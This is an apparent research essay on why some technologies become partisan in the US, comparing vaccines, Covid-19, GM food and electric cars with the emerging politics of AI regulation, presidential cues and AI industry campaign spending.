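Merck also paid Women in Government, a group known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion, to lobby state legislatures. The company gave campaign money to Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, who was popular with religious conservatives. Perry ordered schools to require the vaccine, but the Texas legislature overturned his order before anyone was vaccinated under it. Reporters uncovered the contributions and then Merck's role in the lobbying, and the company ended its lobbying campaign.

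The hepatitis B vaccine also protects against a sexually transmitted virus that causes cancer. The CDC recommended it for all children in the 1990s, and states added it to their school requirements without political controversy. Public health boards, which attract little attention from interest groups, usually made these decisions. In *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines*, Kahan (2013) reports that about 90% of children had received the hepatitis B vaccine while legislatures were fighting over the HPV vaccine. By 2013, only 33% of adolescent girls and 7% of boys had completed the HPV vaccine series.

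Kahan argues that the HPV vaccine could have followed the same route. Without the fast track, regulators would have approved it for both sexes about three years later, and most parents would have first heard of it from their child's doctor. Religious groups had said they would not oppose approval if states did not require the vaccine. In his experiments, people who valued traditional gender roles and individual autonomy thought the vaccine was riskier than people with egalitarian values did, and balanced information widened this difference. But both groups trusted public health experts, and they tended to agree when nothing suggested that the vaccine was a conflict between groups.

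The comparison is imperfect because hepatitis B also spreads through blood and from mother to baby, so parents could think of the vaccine without thinking about their children's sex lives. The difference in vaccination rates also exaggerates the effect of the conflict, because schools required the hepatitis B vaccine but mostly did not require the HPV vaccine. Rhode Island did add the HPV vaccine through the administrative route in 2015, but one small state is weak evidence for a general rule.

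The HPV dispute also did not follow party lines neatly. A Republican governor issued the Texas order, and another Republican, Michele Bachmann, attacked him for it when both were running for president in 2011. Kahan grouped people by values rather than party, so his results do not show how large the partisan gap was.

### News coverage of the HPV dispute

*The Content and Effect of Politicized Health Controversies* (Fowler and Gollust, 2015) combined a national survey experiment with a measure of how often news in each of the 50 states had presented the HPV vaccine as a political dispute. In states where news had done so more often, people were less supportive of HPV vaccine requirements and of state immunisation programmes in general, and had less confidence in doctors and government. Coverage that left out political conflict was associated with higher support, according to Fowler and Gollust's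 summary for The Society Pages (2015).

These are correlations, and journalists may have written more about politics in states where the public was already hostile. The randomised experiment avoids this problem. Among people unlikely to have seen such stories before, reading one clearly reduced confidence in doctors. The evidence that it also reduced support for immunisation programmes was marginal, and in *Why journalists covering vaccinations should drop the politics* (2015) Fowler and Gollust describe the drop as slight. In a later experiment with 3,012 people, *Effects of politicized media coverage* (2022), such stories caused confusion and negative emotions but did not change opinions about policy.

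Political coverage may therefore reduce trust more than it reduces support for a particular policy. None of these results shows that such coverage moved Democrats and Republicans apart, since a fall in trust among everyone would leave the partisan gap unchanged.

The political dispute over school requirements became the main story, and journalists kept mentioning it after states had turned to milder measures such as public education. In early 2015, they were still bringing up Perry's order in stories about measles.

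### Covid-19

American politicians diverged over Covid-19 within weeks. *The Partisan Impact on Local Government Dissemination of COVID-19 Information* summarises a study by Green and colleagues (2020) of how members of Congress discussed the pandemic on Twitter. Democrats wrote more about threats to public health and to workers, while Republicans wrote more about China, businesses and reopening the economy. The researchers could identify a member's party from the content of a tweet 76% of the time. The study measured differences in emphasis, which need not mean opposite positions, since a Republican who tweeted about struggling restaurants could still have supported closing them.

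The parties' later positions on COVID-19 vaccines were not obvious in 2020. *Partisan Differences in Legislators' Discussion of Vaccination on Twitter* analysed 14,519 tweets by state and federal legislators between February and December of that year. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to celebrate the speed of the Trump administration's vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed. If Trump had won the 2020 election, Republicans might have become the more pro-vaccine party, and chance may partly explain which side each party took.

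*Endorsements vs. information* reports an experiment from October 2020, before any vaccine was available. About two-thirds of people who saw no endorsement intended to get vaccinated. An endorsement from Trump reduced that share by 9 points and widened the gap between the parties. One from Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, raised it by 5.5 points, and its effect did not differ by party. When people saw both endorsements, Fauci's cancelled the negative effect of Trump's.

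By the spring of 2021 a Democrat was president, and Democrats were much more willing than Republicans to get vaccinated. *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans* (Pink et al., 2021) tested endorsements on 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans. Those who saw Republican leaders endorse the vaccine reported vaccination intentions about 7% higher than those who saw Democratic leaders endorse it, and about 6% higher than a control group. The Democratic endorsement backfired in one respect, making Republicans less inclined to encourage others to get vaccinated. *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele et al., 2021) found a similar benefit from a video of Trump among 387 unvaccinated Trump voters.

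Trump's endorsement lowered intentions in one study and raised them in two others, probably because the first included Democrats, who could react against him, while the others tested only Republicans or Trump voters. All three studies measured intentions, and some people who said yes in a survey will not have gone to a clinic.

The partisan gap in actual vaccination was large. *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* cites an estimate that 27% of adults were still unvaccinated in late October 2021 and that 60% of the unvaccinated were Republicans. If Republicans made up about 40% of adults, roughly 40% of Republicans were unvaccinated, compared with 18% of other adults.

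Voters in Denmark divided less over the pandemic. Parties across the political spectrum backed the government's restrictions, and the public largely supported them. Rune Slothuus, who studied the Danish welfare reversals, credits this agreement with helping to prevent an American-style split in Aarhus University's *When parties change their position, voters follow*, though he was commenting on the pandemic rather than reporting a study of it. Better evidence comes from Canada. *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* examined 1,260 tweets about Covid-19 by members of the Canadian parliament up to 28 March 2020. Members of all three parties in the study urged people to keep their distance and wash their hands, and none suggested that the danger was exaggerated.

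The same virus reached the United States, Denmark and Canada, so it cannot explain why Americans divided by party. But before the pandemic, voters in Denmark and Canada may already have trusted their governments more than Americans did, or disliked their political opponents less. Agreement among leaders could be a result of those attitudes as well as a cause of public agreement.

### Genetically modified food

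Scientists make genetically modified (GM) crops by altering a plant's DNA directly, for example to make the plant resist insects. Federal regulators decided in 1992, under a Republican president, to treat most GM foods like other foods, and the Democratic administration that followed kept the policy. Seed companies and many farmers had a large stake in the policy. Environmental and consumer groups campaigned against GM crops or for labels on food containing them.

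Many Americans worried about genetically modified (GM) foods, but the share was about the same in both parties. In *The New Food Fights* (2016), Pew found that 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats thought GM foods were worse for people's health than other foods.

The issue reached Congress after Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food and food companies sought a national standard to replace it. Pat Roberts, a Republican senator from Kansas, and Debbie Stabenow, a Democratic senator from Michigan, negotiated a disclosure rule that was weaker than Vermont's. It passed the Senate by 63 to 30 and the House by 306 to 117 in July 2016, and President Obama signed it.

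Both senators came from states with many farmers, so the industry had support in both parties. Its critics were closer to the Democrats, but they never persuaded Democratic leaders to make opposing GM food a party position. Voters who feared GM food therefore had no reason to see that fear as Democratic or Republican.

### Electric cars

Electric cars have sold mainly in Democratic areas since they reached the mass market. Davis, Li and Springel found in *Political Ideology and U.S. Electric Vehicle Adoption* (2026) that about half of all new electric cars registered between 2012 and 2023 went to the 10% most Democratic counties. The pattern hardly changed over those years, and differences in income and petrol prices did not account for it. Democrats and Republicans were about equally able to answer factual questions about the cars, so differences in knowledge are not a good explanation either.

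Some of the difference is practical, since Republicans are more likely to need a truck that can tow and to live far from public chargers. But electric cars also became a symbol of environmental values. In an experiment by Watkins, Zaragoza-Watkins and Vandenbergh (2024), some groups were less likely to choose one after reading that it was popular with the other political side. These groups included conservative Republican men and liberal Democratic women, provided they had no experience of electric cars.

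By March 2026, 47% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans said they would seriously consider an electric car as their next vehicle, according to Pew Research Center's *How appealing are electric vehicles and hybrids to Americans?* (2026). The gap was wider on government policy, with 60% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans saying the government should encourage electric cars.

Tesla, the leading American electric car brand, sold mostly to Democrats, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, moved to the right. He bought Twitter in October 2022, gave about $300 million to Republican candidates in the 2024 election, and then led the Trump administration's cuts to federal agencies. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) cites NBC polls in which the share of Democrats with a negative view of him rose from 28% in August 2021 to 92% in March 2025. The share of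 Republicans with a positive view rose from 30% to 75%.

Gillingham and colleagues estimated how many sales Tesla lost because of this, using monthly car registrations in each county from March 2020 to April 2025. Tesla sales had already been growing faster in Democratic counties than in Republican ones before Musk bought Twitter, so they looked for a break in that trend rather than simply comparing the two groups after the purchase.

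The estimates compare a hypothetical county where everyone votes Democratic with one where everyone votes Republican. Before October 2022, the Democratic county's lead in monthly Tesla purchases grew by about 0.15 cars per 10,000 registered vehicles each month. Afterwards it shrank by about 0.05 a month. After 30 months, this change of 0.2 cars a month meant about six fewer Teslas per 10,000 vehicles in the final month than if the earlier trend had continued. Over the whole period, this method implies about a million lost sales. A second method, which compared Teslas with other electric and hybrid cars in the same counties, gave 1.26 million. Tesla's actual sales were about 1.5 million.

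Both estimates assume that Musk's politics had no effect on Republican buyers. They could also be too high if rival carmakers' new models appealed especially to Democrats for reasons unrelated to Musk. Still, sales of other electric and hybrid cars rose in Democratic counties by almost exactly as much as Tesla's fell, as we would expect if buyers were avoiding Tesla.

Surveys conflict over whether Musk attracted Republicans to Tesla. Flores, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Liberals are less willing to buy Teslas than other electric vehicles*, found that his public image put liberals off without attracting conservatives. Polling described in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk is winning Republican fans. Can Tesla win them over, too?* (2025) shows that Republican interest in buying a Tesla rose by 13 points from August 2024, while Democratic interest fell by 12. One market research firm found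 that Tesla's buyers in 2024 were more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, for the first time in about a decade of its surveys, because Democrats had turned away from the brand. Many Republicans evidently came to like the company but still did not want an electric car.

Musk's turn to the right did little to make electric cars less partisan. Amanda Carrico, a co-author of the Flores study, had thought a conservative champion might have that effect, but she told CU Boulder's *Liberals hit the brakes on buying Teslas* (2025) that it had not happened. Liberals' interest in other electric cars also began to fall. Pew found that the share of Democrats who would consider an electric car dropped from 58% in 2022 to 47% in 2026. Some buyers who abandoned Tesla may have bought hybrids.

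More recent polls suggest that Republican opposition to electric cars may be softening, though groups that promote the cars paid for the polls. In one, the share of Republicans who thought electric cars were for people who see the world differently from them fell from 59% in 2023 to 49% in November 2025, InsideEVs reports. That poll covered only 600 voters, all from households with incomes above $50,000 (Ferris, 2026, *Republican opposition to EVs may be softening, poll finds*). ZETA's *New Poll Finds EV Divide Is More Generational Than Political* (2026) puts the partisan gap at 12 points, far below Pew's 30, but ZETA asked about the next five years rather than the next car. Tesla itself has not recovered, and in December 2026 *Tesla brand sentiment* (Woo, 2026) reported that it ranked last among electric car buyers.

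### What separates the divided cases from the others

The table adds the hepatitis B vaccine to the five main cases.

| Case | Who spoke first | Party leaders | Groups with a stake | When voters divided | Size of the partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Leaders of both parties | Divided by 1980, closer now | Utilities and building unions; environmental groups | By 2016 at the latest | 10 to 28 points |
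| HPV vaccine | Merck and its lobbyists | Republicans split among themselves | Merck; women's groups; religious conservatives | 2006–07, by values | Not measured by party |
| Hepatitis B vaccine | CDC | No dispute | Little activity by interest groups | No visible division | None reported |
| Covid-19 | Health officials and politicians | Divided in early 2020 | Businesses; health workers | 2020–21 | About 22 points on being unvaccinated, Republicans against everyone else |
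| GM food | Federal regulators | Mostly agreed | Seed companies and farmers; environmental and consumer groups | Did not divide | 1 point on health risk |
| Electric cars | Carmakers and environmentalists | Divided over subsidies | Carmakers; environmental groups | By 2012, in sales | 30 points on buying one |

Open disagreement between the parties' leaders best distinguishes the technologies that became partisan from those that did not. Leaders disagreed over Covid-19, electric cars and, for a long time, nuclear power, and voters divided along party lines too. Leaders largely agreed on GM food, and voters did not divide. The HPV vaccine fits this pattern less well, because the conflict was within the Republican Party.

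Technologies seem more likely to become partisan when the interest groups on each side belong to different parties. Farmers had allies in both parties, whereas Merck's lobbying set a women's group close to the Democrats against religious conservatives close to the Republicans. Public worry and corporate money don't explain the difference, since about four in ten Americans thought GM food was unhealthy without the issue becoming partisan, and large companies had a stake in almost every case. The two vaccines suggest that a vote in a legislature makes it easier to start a partisan fight, but Congress voted on GM labels without a party split. This evidence suggests that widespread fear of AI would not be enough to divide the parties.

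Five cases are a very weak basis for such a rule. Suppose a researcher considers ten possible conditions, and a coin toss decides whether each is present in each case. Any one condition has a 1 in 32 chance of matching all five outcomes, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 27%. The cases are also not a fair sample, because researchers study technologies that caused trouble and seldom study those, such as microwave ovens, that Democrats and Republicans never fought over.

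Disagreement between party leaders is the best-supported condition for a technology becoming partisan, but it is also the hardest to interpret. Electric car sales already followed party lines in 2012, so leaders who later fought over subsidies may have been responding to a division among their voters. The Covid-19 endorsement experiments are better evidence that leaders can cause such a division.

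## What politicians have signalled about AI

Earlier technologies divided voters by party mostly where party leaders disagreed in public. President Trump and leading Democrats now disagree in public about AI, but much of what politicians have done about it is too technical or too mixed for most voters to recognize as a party position. A signal is clear if someone can tell from the headline alone which party it comes from and which side it takes. By that standard, Trump's social media posts of September 2026 were the clearest so far, and votes in Congress among the least clear.

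### Orders and posts from the president

Trump repealed President Biden's AI order when he returned to office in January 2025, and that December he signed an order against state AI laws. According to *The Most Likely Outcomes of Trump’s Order Targeting State AI Laws* (Bateman, Leicht and colleagues, 2025), the order directed the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states, the Commerce Department to list the laws that deserved a challenge, and all agencies to look for grants they could withhold from states that regulated too much. The order named only one law, Colorado's AI Act, and most of its effects depended on court cases that could take years.

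The order was a weak cue for ordinary voters because it concerned who should regulate AI rather than whether AI is dangerous, and a Republican could read it either as support for American business or as an attack on states' authority. People who follow politics closely could learn more from it. Jon Bateman wrote that it moved the Republicans towards becoming the "pro-AI" party, because Trump defines the party's public image. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, agreed that the order had clarified political alignments, but in March 2026 they still saw few leaders taking a strong stand.

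On 14 September 2026, Trump called the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" a "HOAX" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He was responding to Elon Musk and the heads of the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, who had called for more government oversight after a series of hacks by AI agents. He suggested that the people asking for guardrails had also warned about climate change. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that he accused Democrats of stoking panic about AI, which he grouped with the Russia investigation and his impeachments.

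Voters can understand these posts without knowing anything about AI policy. The posts address the danger itself, which the December 2025 order did not, and link it to climate change, on which the parties' voters are already far apart. By blaming Democrats, Trump also gave Republicans an out-party cue, although the warnings he was answering had come from company executives.

Some of Trump's allies have tried to tie AI safety to other things that conservatives dislike. That month a memo by one of his outside political advisers circulated in the White House. It was about effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible through philanthropy and has ties to AI safety research. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, report that the adviser blamed the movement for building "the AI-doom pipeline" and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario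 Amodei, among its builders. He also brought up abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds. Amodei says he is not a member of the movement. Few voters will see the memo, but Republican politicians and broadcasters could repeat its description of the people who worry about AI.

Two weeks after the posts, Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and that Trump called the promise "morally binding". The accord mentions future "laws or regulations" but proposes none. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back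 data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

In December the AI companies set dates for their earlier promises, agreeing to hire outside auditors by the 31st and setting January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

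The accord made the message of the president's posts less clear to voters, because he had called the danger a hoax and now wanted companies to submit to safety audits. It also left the parties closer on policy than their language suggests. Leading Democrats want independent experts to evaluate advanced models, and the White House wants outside auditors to check the companies that build them. The two sides differ mainly on whether the law should require these checks.

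### Votes in Congress and the states

Votes in Congress gave voters an early sign that the parties were moving apart on race, but Congress has given them little such evidence on AI. The closest thing to a national test was in the summer of 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to pass a moratorium on state AI laws. It failed in the Senate after other Republicans backed out, according to the Daily Herald's *The surprising issue driving a wedge between Trump and his MAGA base*. Sanders and Schneier describe the opposition as essentially unanimous.

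Voters can't learn how the parties differ from a nearly unanimous vote. The vote may also make the parties look more united than they are, since supporters of a measure that is sure to fail gain little by voting for it. That autumn the administration pressed Congress to try again, if necessary by adding the measure to a defence bill. As opposition grew, it raised the possibility of the executive order.

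The Republican Congress otherwise focused on promoting AI and declined to pass bills restricting it, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Bills that never reach the floor leave no record of who supported them, so voters could not learn the parties' positions from them either.

State legislatures have been more active on AI, often with support from both parties. The Daily Herald reports that by late 2025 legislators had proposed AI laws in every state, and that both Republican and Democratic states had passed some. Texas banned governments from using AI to decide who gets welfare benefits, and California protected whistleblowers at AI companies. Florida's Republican legislature required disclaimers on political advertisements that use AI, according to the Washington news outlet NOTUS.

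Most of these laws cover particular uses of AI, so they are weak evidence of agreement about the most advanced models. California regulates those models through SB 53, which Scott Singer, one of Bateman's co-authors, describes as a compromise with industry support. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Both states are Democratic. The parties may also be starting to divide over data centres, but the evidence comes from only one state. Mills and Curi report that legislators proposed bans in states run by each party, but that by late October 2026 only New York had passed a moratorium.

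### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Local Republican and Democratic politicians moved closer together when AI first became widely known. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports on two surveys of elected county, town and city officials, one in spring 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, with 524 respondents, and one a year later with 504. The table shows the share who agreed that government should regulate AI.

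| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 75% | 43% | 32 points |
| 2023 | 84% | 68% | 16 points |

The gap halved because Republicans moved 25 points and Democrats nine. The 16-point fall has a margin of error of about 11 points at these sample sizes, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But because the two surveys questioned different people, they cannot show whether individual officials changed their minds.

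Officials of both parties expected AI to have similar effects, with a few modest differences. They disagreed more about policy, and Democrats were more favourable to most of the specific measures in the survey. The state legislators whom Jacobson and colleagues questioned in 2021 had divided the same way.

Local officials are also not closely involved in the national debate over AI. A majority thought they were unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and about half felt too poorly informed to do so. Their answers are most useful as a baseline from 2023, before any president had called AI risk a hoax. By then, greater attention to AI had coincided with a smaller partisan gap among politicians, contrary to the idea that attention always divides the parties.

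### Democratic campaign messages

Democrats were initially open to AI. Biden's order required companies to share safety test results with the government, but it also directed federal agencies to adopt the technology. During 2026 the party's likely presidential candidates became much more critical.

Mills and Curi describe an analysis by the research firm Upswing of statements by 21 possible 2028 candidates, including Gavin Newsom, Kamala Harris, Pete Buttigieg and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. It covered nearly 30,000 posts on X and 3,868 press releases from 1 January to 15 October. Over that period, mentions of technology nearly quadrupled in the posts and nearly tripled in the press releases, where only jobs and the economy came up more often.

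The count measures talk about technology, not about AI risk. The press releases focused on data centres and on banning phones in schools, and voters learn nothing about advanced AI from a phone ban. Upswing did the count for Reset Tech, which campaigns for technology regulation, and the published figures include no Republicans for comparison. A voter who followed these politicians would more likely have learned that Democrats were worried about electricity bills and children than that they feared a loss of human control over AI.

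That may explain why Wilkins (2026), in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, could argue in September that neither party was willing to exploit public distrust of AI companies. A politician can criticise a data centre without proposing any limit on the models that run in it. Calling for such limits is riskier because it invites opposition from the industry's super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections.

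Some Democratic candidates in the November midterms sent clearer signals. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated the Republican governor after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centres. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat a Republican senator whom he called "the face of data centers", according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, wanted an independent agency with power to police AI companies. His proposal was the closest of the three to AI risk, but it was also more complicated than a moratorium.

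Other Democrats are friendlier to the industry. Sara Jacobs, who helps lead an AI working group of House Democrats, said in late 2025 that neither party's coalition was uniform on technology. Zoe Lofgren, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, promises "responsible regulations" that also foster innovation. This kind of dissent is hard for voters to notice, because a politician who promises both safety and innovation can justify voting for almost any bill. Haven (2026), in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can’t Repeat Congress’s Tech Governance Failures*, warns that both parties have long yielded to the industry's money and threats, and expects the companies to court Democrats now that the party has won Congress.

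Since the election, Democrats have announced plans for the Congress that meets in January. Claims Journal reports that Chuck Schumer, the likely Senate majority leader, wants to protect consumers from the energy costs of data centres. Representative Lori Trahan will propose independent evaluation of leading models and clearer liability when AI systems cause harm. Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants AI executives to testify under oath. More people could see televised hearings than hear about any of the bills, most of which Trump is likely to oppose.

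### Republican dissent

Some Republicans openly opposed the December 2025 order before Trump signed it. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida compared the attempt to block state AI laws to mask mandates during the pandemic and warned about the power of "massive companies" over society. Governors Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and Spencer Cox of Utah also objected, and Cox cited social media's harm to children. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and other Republicans argued that AI's rapid growth could damage the party's appeal to working-class voters.

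NOTUS found several House members who wanted states to keep a role. Byron Donalds of Florida opposed a blanket federal moratorium, and Clay Higgins called the states a "petri dish" for AI policy. Mike Lawler of New York wanted a federal framework but did not rule out state laws. Chapin Fay, a Republican strategist, warned congressional leaders in a memo against tying the party to a "historically unpopular tech industry".

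This dissent was public and came from well-known people, so it should have weakened the president's cue. A Republican who worries about AI can find a party leader who agrees, as Democrats who opposed busing could. DeSantis's comparison with mask mandates also lets Republicans see AI regulation as a defence of freedom, which is easier for them to support than a position they associate with Democrats.

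But the dissenters talked mostly about children, jobs, energy prices and states' rights. A voter could agree with them on all of these and still accept Trump's view that a machine takeover is a hoax. Mills and Curi report that by late October 2026 Republicans were distancing themselves from Trump on AI to varying degrees, and DeSantis remained one of the loudest advocates of state regulation.

### Attacks on chatbots as politically biased

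Politicians have also criticised bias in AI products. In July 2025 Trump issued an order against "woke AI" in the federal government, meaning AI with a progressive political slant, and Musk has blamed left-wing bias in AI on its training data. Some Democrats have complained instead that AI systems repeat the racial and gender bias in what people write.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested whether such accusations matter. In December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with ChatGPT over three rounds. Each held a view that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control is beneficial, and the chatbot tried to change it.

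Before the conversation, DiGiuseppe and Robison randomly assigned people to one of four groups. A control group saw a blank screen. A second group read that chatbots have biases in no particular direction, which companies try to correct. The third read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources close to the party they opposed. The fourth read a stronger version, with information about the possible politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party (Trump for Democrats, Nancy Pelosi for Republicans).

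Agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 in the control group, and by 0.86 points among people who saw the strong warning. The strong warning therefore reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28% (95% interval 16% to 40%), while the lighter warning reduced it by 23%. About 34% of the control group abandoned their view entirely, compared with 22% of those who saw the strong warning. People who saw the strong warning also wrote and argued more, which suggests that they were defending their side rather than losing interest.

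The warning worked on supporters of both parties, with no significant difference between them. Republicans in the control group were already more likely to think ChatGPT was biased against them, but most people had no strong opinion about its politics, so distrust of chatbots could still take hold among supporters of either party, or both. The warnings also slightly reduced trust in AI chatbots as a source of reliable information.

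The experiment is limited as evidence about politicians because researchers wrote the warnings and participants gave their final answers straight after the conversation. It also concerns trust in a product. Someone who thinks ChatGPT is "woke" may want a chatbot with different politics without thinking that advanced AI is dangerous.

### Parties in other countries

Politicians outside the United States also divide over AI along the lines of older economic disputes. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, including the US Congress, between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model to find and classify the 5,317 speeches about AI and work, and compared its judgements with 728 human codings.

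Radical-left politicians described AI as a threat to workers in about nine in ten of their speeches that took a clear view. Conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right parties described it as an opportunity in 80% to 86% of theirs. Social democrats described it each way about equally often. Of all the proposals speakers made, 55% were to support and invest in AI, 22% were to regulate or restrict it, and 2% were to compensate workers who lose out.

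Radical right parties sided with the mainstream right on AI and spoke of national competitiveness and the danger of falling behind. Trump made a similar argument, that regulation would help China. The radical right's position is surprising because earlier research had found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to support these parties, which would give the parties a reason to attack AI.

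Macy and colleagues ran the same debate in ten separate groups. The nearest real-world equivalent is a comparison of parliaments, and its results favour the view that parties' positions on AI follow from what they already stand for. If chance decided those positions, the average differences between left and right would be small. The comparison is imperfect because politicians in different countries copy each other, and averages can hide countries where the sides are reversed. The speeches are also about jobs, so they do not show how parties would divide over catastrophic risk.

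Chueri and Törnberg also found that parties in government spoke more favourably of AI than opposition parties of the same type in the same country. Some of the difference between Republicans and Democrats over AI may therefore come from which party holds the presidency. A Democrat who won in 2028 would have new reasons to praise data centres and economic growth.

### Signals that would produce lock-in, and signals that would prevent it

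There was little sign of lock-in among Republicans in early December 2026, when they could still disagree with Trump about state AI laws and keep their standing. The closest to an exception is Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who resigned from the House in January 2026. She fought the moratorium and later broke with Trump, and the break changed the course of her career. But she also cited the strikes on Iran and the Epstein files, so her case does not show how dissent on AI alone would affect a Republican's standing. It would be a stronger sign of lock-in if Trump endorsed a primary challenger because the incumbent had voted for AI regulation, and the challenger won. Other Republicans would then have a reason to stay quiet, and their voters would hear only one side. A Democratic primary in which activists removed a member for siding with AI companies would have the same effect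 on Democrats.

Repeated party-line votes are the most likely such signal in 2027. Democrats will control which bills reach the floor, and Trump has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules. Lee's work on presidents suggests that his opposition would itself make Republicans less likely to support a bill. If the House passed a testing requirement with Democratic votes and Trump vetoed it, voters would see a simple disagreement that campaigns could repeat for years. To override the veto, Democrats would need two-thirds of both chambers, and therefore many Republicans. Democrats may instead add AI rules to routine bills that Congress has to pass each year, and then voters would have no separate vote on AI to hear about.

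A presidential nominee's position on AI could reach far more people than any vote in Congress, as the positions of both parties' nominees on civil rights did in 1964. The equivalent in 2028 would be a Democrat who made the dangers of advanced AI a central theme and a Republican who called them a hoax. A campaign about electricity bills would do less to make AI risk partisan, because it would divide the parties mainly over data centres.

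Trump could do the most to prevent lock-in. After the midterms, the journalist Shakeel Hashim predicted that Congress would pass a bill on the most advanced models early in 2027 and that Trump might sign it, according to Newsroom America. In Barber and Pope's experiments, many Republicans followed Trump towards liberal positions. The accord already commits him to outside audits, and if he signed a law making them compulsory, Republican voters would hear their own leader support AI safety rules. Some Democrats might like the rules less once he backed them, but they would still hear their own leaders defend them.

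Republican dissenters could also keep AI risk from becoming a settled partisan issue without Trump's support. To do so, they would have to win primaries while defending AI regulation, and talk about the largest risks as well as children and states' rights. Trump cannot run again in 2028, and Basu reports that he treats the AI boom as his own and the safety campaign as an attack on his legacy. The party's position depends so heavily on him that it may not outlast his presidency unless the next Republican nominee adopts it.

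## What donors and media signal about AI

Donors can make an issue partisan in two ways. They can change the positions politicians take, by helping candidates who agree with them or by making others afraid to disagree. Voters can also infer from donations which party is on which side of an issue. A voter who has never heard of an AI bill may still know that technology companies donated to the president's inauguration.

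An industry that donates to both parties may keep the parties' positions close together, as farming interests with allies in both parties probably did on genetically modified food. But voters can respond only to donations they hear about, and one party's donors may get far more publicity than the other's. In 2026 the AI industry's election groups supported candidates in both parties, but many Democratic ads presented technology money as a Republican problem.

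### Two networks with opposite aims

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a count cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Most of the money came from two networks.

Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state AI laws. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports, based on federal filings, that the group received $125 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders.

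Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's parent organisation, Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending at least some of that money on elections.

Each network has one super PAC for Democratic candidates and another for Republicans. Meta has its own groups, including a pair, one for each party, to which it was giving $65 million in total, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) says that AI companies are copying the cryptocurrency industry. Sledge describes that industry's method as using a very large fund to reward friendly politicians in both parties and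 punish the others.

### Ads that left out AI

Few voters could have told from the networks' ads that AI was the reason for them. Leading the Future funded one ad praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, and another praising a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's groups also praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience. Koltai notes that none of these ads mentioned AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) also found no mention of AI in ads for the Texas primaries from groups with general names such as Jobs and Democracy PAC.

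Such ads can help a candidate win without giving voters any cue about AI. They appealed to feelings about Trump, so they may have reinforced the existing party divide, but they did not link AI to either party.

The conservative group Alliance for a Better Future ran a more explicit ad in the Kansas Senate race. It promoted AI and warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would try to regulate it "for their benefit" (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). Both are prominent figures on the left, so the ad gave Republican viewers an out-party cue against regulation. AI groups spent only $81,000 on the race, and the Republican lost.

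### Whether the giving was bipartisan

Citation Needed's *Networks* breaks down the two networks' spending by party, from filings up to the middle of 2026.

| Purpose | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting Democrats | $7.2 million | $15.6 million |
| Supporting Republicans | $9.3 million | $4.7 million |
| Opposing Democrats | $8.0 million | None |
| Opposing Republicans | None | $0.1 million |

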